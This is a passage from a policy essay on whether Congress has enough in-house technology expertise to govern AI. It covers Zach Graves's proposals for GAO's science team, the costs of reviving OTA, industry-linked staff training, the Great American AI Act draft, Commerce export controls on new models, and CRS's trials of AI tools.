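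The CRS model was his most ambitious proposal. By law CRS has "complete research independence and the maximum practicable administrative independence" within the Library of Congress. The same status would let STAA's director set research methods and approve reports without following an auditor's rules. But it might also cut STAA off from people it needs. The team contributed to 212 GAO reports in 2024 and often draws on other teams when it advises Congress. Graves and Schuman acknowledged this risk in 2020 and advised against separating the staff completely.

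A separate budget line for STAA would also give a hostile majority a target like OTA, which was easy to abolish partly because it was small and stood alone in the budget. But STAA isn't safe inside GAO's budget either. Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) recounts how House members tried in 2025 to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to require Congress's approval before it could sue for the release of money that the president had withheld. They failed, but a cut that large would almost certainly have affected STAA, which had no part in the dispute. GAO could at least publish what the team costs each year, which would give appropriators most of the information Graves wants without creating a separate line that could be cut.

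Republican senators who had served on OTA's board, including Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley, defended the office in 1995 but lost. An advisory board may therefore win an office a few committed supporters but still fail to save it if party leaders want to close it.

Graves's proposal for a Senate-confirmed adviser fits poorly with what he and Schuman wrote the year before. They warned that letting the president appoint the heads of congressional agencies weakens the separation of powers, and that Senate confirmation can leave the House without a voice. A Senate-confirmed post would normally have both problems. The Academy's version, an adviser in a separate congressional office, looks easier to defend.

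STAA has also lost an important backer in Gene Dodaro, the former Comptroller General, whom Graves credited with much of its growth. In 2020, Graves and Schuman doubted that such backing would be enough in the long run. GAO has had an acting head since December 2025, according to MeriTalk.

### GAO's defence of its record

In November 2022 Matthew Mittelsteadt, a harsher critic than Graves, wrote that GAO's research was "glacial" and that the agency had produced only five reports centred on AI and lacked a strong corps of dedicated experts. Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, replied in The Hill that this view was out of date. He wrote that STAA had tripled in size in three years, had worked with 23 committees and had issued 48 technology assessments and short explainers. Its AI training sessions had reached more than 500 congressional staff.

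Persons had a good answer on staffing but not on speed, since he didn't say how long a study took. GAO's 2025 report offers a better answer. GAO's experts gave technical advice on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024, and they helped one committee's staff continuously for six months while the staff prepared several AI bills. Graves wants more of this kind of informal contact with experts.

GAO's record on full assessments is weaker, and Congress gets far fewer long studies from STAA than it did from OTA. STAA published six assessments in 2024. When Senator Harry Reid argued for abolishing OTA in 1995, he complained that it had produced only 50 major reports the year before. His figures should be treated with caution, because in the same speech he credited CRS with 11,000 reports when its own annual report listed 1,291 products. But he wanted OTA closed and had no reason to inflate its output.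 STAA's staff also work on audits, Spotlights and requests for advice, which explains part of the difference.

GAO also says it has "substantially closed" the gaps the Academy found. It is judging its own work, and it supports the claim mostly with counts of reports, briefings and meetings. The claim is fairly convincing for short reports and consultation. But for horizon scanning, the largest gap, GAO's main new product was a single report on three technologies: gene editing, making semiconductor crystals in space, and biodegradable plastics. A second report followed in April 2026.

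In May 2025, 34 representatives were still asking for $6 million to restore OTA, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment*. In 2019, Graves suggested that appropriators commission an outside evaluation of STAA's assessments, like the one of GAO's first study in 2002. Such an evaluation would be a better test of whether STAA can replace OTA than the number of reports it publishes.

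## Why Graves thinks weak expertise leaves Congress poorly placed to govern AI

On 29 November 2023 Graves took part in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators heard from invited experts. *Statement of Zachary Graves* deals mainly with copyright. Graves thought existing law and the courts could settle many disputes over training data and AI-generated works, and he pointed out that streaming, digitised books and search engines had raised similar fears. He said any new law should put the progress of science and the arts ahead of the interests of any one group of rights holders.

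On AI in general he urged caution. ChatGPT was not yet a year old, and he warned that overly risk-averse rules could block many useful applications. He advised Congress to pass narrow rules in areas it understood well, and meanwhile to build expertise in federal agencies and in Congress itself. For Congress he wanted:

- more committee staff
- more money for CRS and GAO, including GAO's work to take over OTA's mission
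- a closer relationship with the National Academies, with simpler contracting
- more AI expertise in the Copyright Office and the rest of the Library of Congress.

Only the request about the Copyright Office and the Library is specific to AI. The rest largely repeats what Graves told Congress before ChatGPT existed.

### From generalist staff to poor AI law

The statement is short, and Graves did not explain in it how weak expertise leads to bad AI policy. Some of the reasoning has to come from his earlier work on technology in general:

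1. AI changes fast. Graves said this at the forum, where he described new tools and important research appearing every month.
2. Staff who cover many subjects can't judge what people tell them about AI. This is an inference from his work with Schuman on shrinking committee staffs.
3. People with a stake in the outcome then supply the knowledge. Graves has said this about technology policy as a whole. In Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech*, he said that staff can easily get opinions from lobbyists, think tanks and academics, but that many of these experts have other motives.
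4. Congress passes poor rules as a result. The R Street Institute's *Bring in the nerds*, his 2018 paper with Kosar, warned that failure to understand technology "invites techno-panics and bad policymaking".
5. Where Congress can't write rules at all, it leaves the matter to the executive. This is also an inference, from his and Schuman's account of how Congress has lost power.

There is fairly good evidence that congressional staff know too little about AI and that outsiders fill the gap. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at Graves's foundation, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of it went to lobbying on AI. Rep. Mark Takano (2023) and other lawmakers warned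 that gaps in members' expertise make it easy for companies to become Congress's advisers on AI.

The evidence that weak expertise produces bad law is mostly individual cases. In a 2023 report, the Brennan Center for Justice described a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras on the Mexican border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011, but it never worked properly. Signs of trouble had appeared by 2007, but apparently nobody raised them in oversight, and Congress seems to have relied on assurances from Boeing, the contractor. The case fits Graves's argument closely, but it can't show how often such failures happen or how many of them better staff would prevent.

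### The cost of a new OTA

Transformer puts OTA's final annual budget at $45 million in today's money. Graves told the outlet that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The article has no breakdown of his estimate, so it is hard to check. Pay is one plausible reason for the higher figure, since AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress couldn't match.

Supporters have asked for much less. The coalition letter that Graves signed in November 2026 requests $20 million, a fifth of his own estimate. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill to revive the office specifies no funding. The most recent request before the bill was for $6 million. A small budget may be sensible for the first year, but the sponsors want the office to cover AI, fusion energy, biotechnology and other subjects, and to answer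 questions within two weeks. With $6 million, it would probably disappoint members early, and Congress could easily close an office with few satisfied users.

Graves also said that a new office would have to suit a Congress that is less centred on committees than it was in the 1990s. This year's main AI proposal in the House, for example, has two lead authors who sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee but have no leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Under OTA's old rules, they would have needed a committee chair or the office's board to request a study for them.

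### AI training and its sponsors

While Congress lacks such an office, outside groups train its staff. Graves's foundation runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week, part-time course. The third round had 20 fellows from think tanks, government, industry and universities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). With two other organisations, the foundation also runs a network for almost 40 people in more senior positions, some of them from Congress, who travelled to San Francisco to meet leading AI developers. Stanford University holds a three-day boot camp for congressional staff. The August 2026 programme was to include talks by industry leaders as well as academics, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

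Critics say technology fellowships too often have links to the industry. Kosar told Transformer he considers the fellowships broadly positive, but asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

Graves made a similar point about his own profession, telling the Washington Monthly that think tanks "have donors and ideologies" and that the quality of their work is very inconsistent. The same is true of his own foundation, the Foundation for American Innovation. In March 2026 it launched a separate advocacy group for energy and AI policy (*Quarterly Update Q1 2026*, 2026). A few months later Dean Ball, a senior fellow on AI there, took a job at OpenAI while keeping a non-resident post at the foundation. This doesn't show that the training is slanted, and staff can learn things from developers that they would struggle to learn elsewhere. But staff who have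 taken the course still need someone without donors to check what it taught, which is Graves's own argument for funding CRS and GAO.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would subject developers of the most advanced models to reporting requirements, outside audits and possible civil penalties, and would protect whistleblowers, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The sponsors wanted comments from experts and the public before introducing a bill, they said in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*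 (2026).

Opponents responded the same day. A group of House Democrats said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

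More in-house expertise would probably have improved the draft. Someone has to decide which developers the law covers and what auditors should test for, and should check whether enough qualified auditors exist. GAO or a revived OTA could have studied audits before drafting began. But expertise would probably not have settled the dispute over state laws, which is about who should have power over AI companies. The Democratic commission rejected the draft even after spending months consulting industry, labour and academics.

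Experts on the committee's staff might have made more difference to where the draft's ideas came from. Graves's foundation says that the draft is "structured like" a proposal by Ball, and that the $100 million requested for a federal AI testing centre is in line with what another of its researchers recommended. Think tanks like to claim credit, and a similar structure doesn't prove that the sponsors borrowed it. If they did, they took the outline of a major AI bill from a group whose fellow was about to join, or had just joined, one of the companies the bill would regulate. That would support Graves's argument about outside advice, with his own foundation as the example. A committee with its own experts might have chosen the same outline, but it would have been better able to test it against alternatives.

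### Export controls on new models

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (Steidler, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic alerted the administration to Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous for public release. Shortly before the draft Act appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers share their most advanced models with the government for a security review up to 30 days before release. The order did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

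Congress did not vote on any of these decisions, because Commerce used powers it already had. A technology assessment takes a year or more, so a new one could not have helped in the 19 days before Anthropic's models returned. An expert on a committee's staff could have questioned the department about its reasons. Expertise might have mattered more in 2024 or 2025, when a committee that anticipated the problem could have written a law on when the government may hold back a model, for how long and with what right of appeal.

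Congress probably would not have passed such a law, because it would have restricted a president whose party controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how its reviews worked. Better staff would know what to ask for, but the majority decides whether to issue a subpoena. Lack of political will explains Congress's inaction here at least as well as lack of expertise.

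### Loper Bright and expertise in the executive branch

Congress has often dealt with technical subjects by writing a broad law and letting an agency fill in the details. That became riskier in 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Suppose a law requires developers to test their models for "severe risks", and an agency decides that these include helping amateur hackers. If a developer sues, the judge now decides what the words mean, and the agency can lose even if its reading is reasonable. Congress can prevent this by listing the risks in the law, but it then needs people who understand those risks.

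Noveck told the House that the ruling had moved responsibility from agency specialists to already overstretched congressional offices. POPVOX Foundation's *119th House Rules Recommendations* also predicted a significant strain on Congress. The forum took place seven months before the ruling, so Graves could not have made this argument there, but it strengthens his case for committee staff.

The ruling does leave Congress an easier option, which is to pass a law expressly authorising an agency to define a term. Judges must respect that choice within limits, so Congress could tell an agency to set the testing standards instead of writing them itself. Some conservatives also think Congress should start by using its existing staff better. *Building Up Congress* (2025), from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, accepts that Congress may need more resources but would begin by giving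 committees back their leading role in making policy. Graves has worked on procedure too. His Foundation for American Innovation and Schuman's American Governance Institute jointly published proposals for new House rules in *Renovating the People's House*.

If agencies keep writing the details, the experts could work in the agencies rather than in Congress. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing centre for which the draft Act requests $100 million. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre has agreements to evaluate models from all five leading American developers before release. Congress has nothing similar, and building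 a second testing programme there would be wasteful. Graves thinks a full replacement for OTA would also cost about $100 million.

Congress still needs some experts who don't work for the president. The America First Policy Institute wants the centre to carry out the administration's AI priorities, which is a normal job for an executive agency but leaves it poorly placed to judge the administration. The centre also belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic's models off the market. Its expertise isn't secure either. The American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Haley Stevens had warned that the centre's parent agency was losing talent and institutional knowledge. In 2023 Graves asked for expertise in both Congress and the executive branch, and that still seems the better answer.

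### AI tools at the Congressional Research Service

AI could also do some of the work that Graves wants more people to do. The Committee on House Administration held a hearing on this in June 2026 with Karen Donfried, the director of CRS. CRS had tested six language models, and none could summarise bills accurately. It then divided the job into smaller steps and looked for those that AI could do, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can start with them. Donfried said that CRS could train a model on legislative data if the Library of Congress got the money for an AI platform. For now, she advised members to "go to CRS first".

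She has an obvious interest in giving that advice, but accuracy matters a great deal to an agency that promises authoritative answers. Her test is also weak evidence about what AI can do for Congress from now on, because the committee's account doesn't identify the six models and newer ones are considerably more capable. Other legislatures already use AI for related work. Noveck described a Brazilian system that helps staff analyse bills, find suitable experts and spot conflicting amendments.

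AI models weaken part of Graves's case. If staff won't read a long technology assessment, a model can summarise it and answer their questions in minutes, which partly makes up for low absorptive capacity. An office might then need fewer people for routine research. But an AI law would regulate the companies that make the best models. A committee that relied on one of those models to judge the law would have a similar problem to one that relied on lobbyists, and it would need experts to notice if the answers were slanted.

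### Building capacity as a reason to wait

A company that wants no regulation can safely support more training for Congress, because training takes years and nobody can say when it is complete. Graves's 2023 statement could be suspected of (intentionally or not) helping to delay regulation in this way, since he combined his request for expertise with a warning against overly cautious rules. On copyright, his preference for existing law also suited AI developers better than the rights holders who wanted new protections.

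His later work suggests that he does not want Congress to wait in every case. In 2026 he, Ball and a colleague led an open letter asking Congress to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA during its current session, because AI may make it easier to build biological weapons. The request matches his 2023 advice to pass narrow rules in well-understood areas. It is limited evidence of his willingness to regulate AI companies, because the checks would fall mainly on firms that make or sell genetic material. The heads of major AI companies signed the letter.

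People who favour stricter regulation, and who are not obvious allies of companies that want to delay it, also want Congress to hire experts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, Moran (2026) argued that Congress should "staff up". In *I Want My OTA* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objected to Congress having to learn about technology from the people selling it.

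Congress can hire experts and pass laws at the same time, so the call for more expertise causes delay only if members wait for that expertise before acting. Delay would also do more harm if Congress adopted the draft Act's three-year block on state laws without its federal rules. Lawmakers in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's count, and for now those states can act while Congress builds its expertise.
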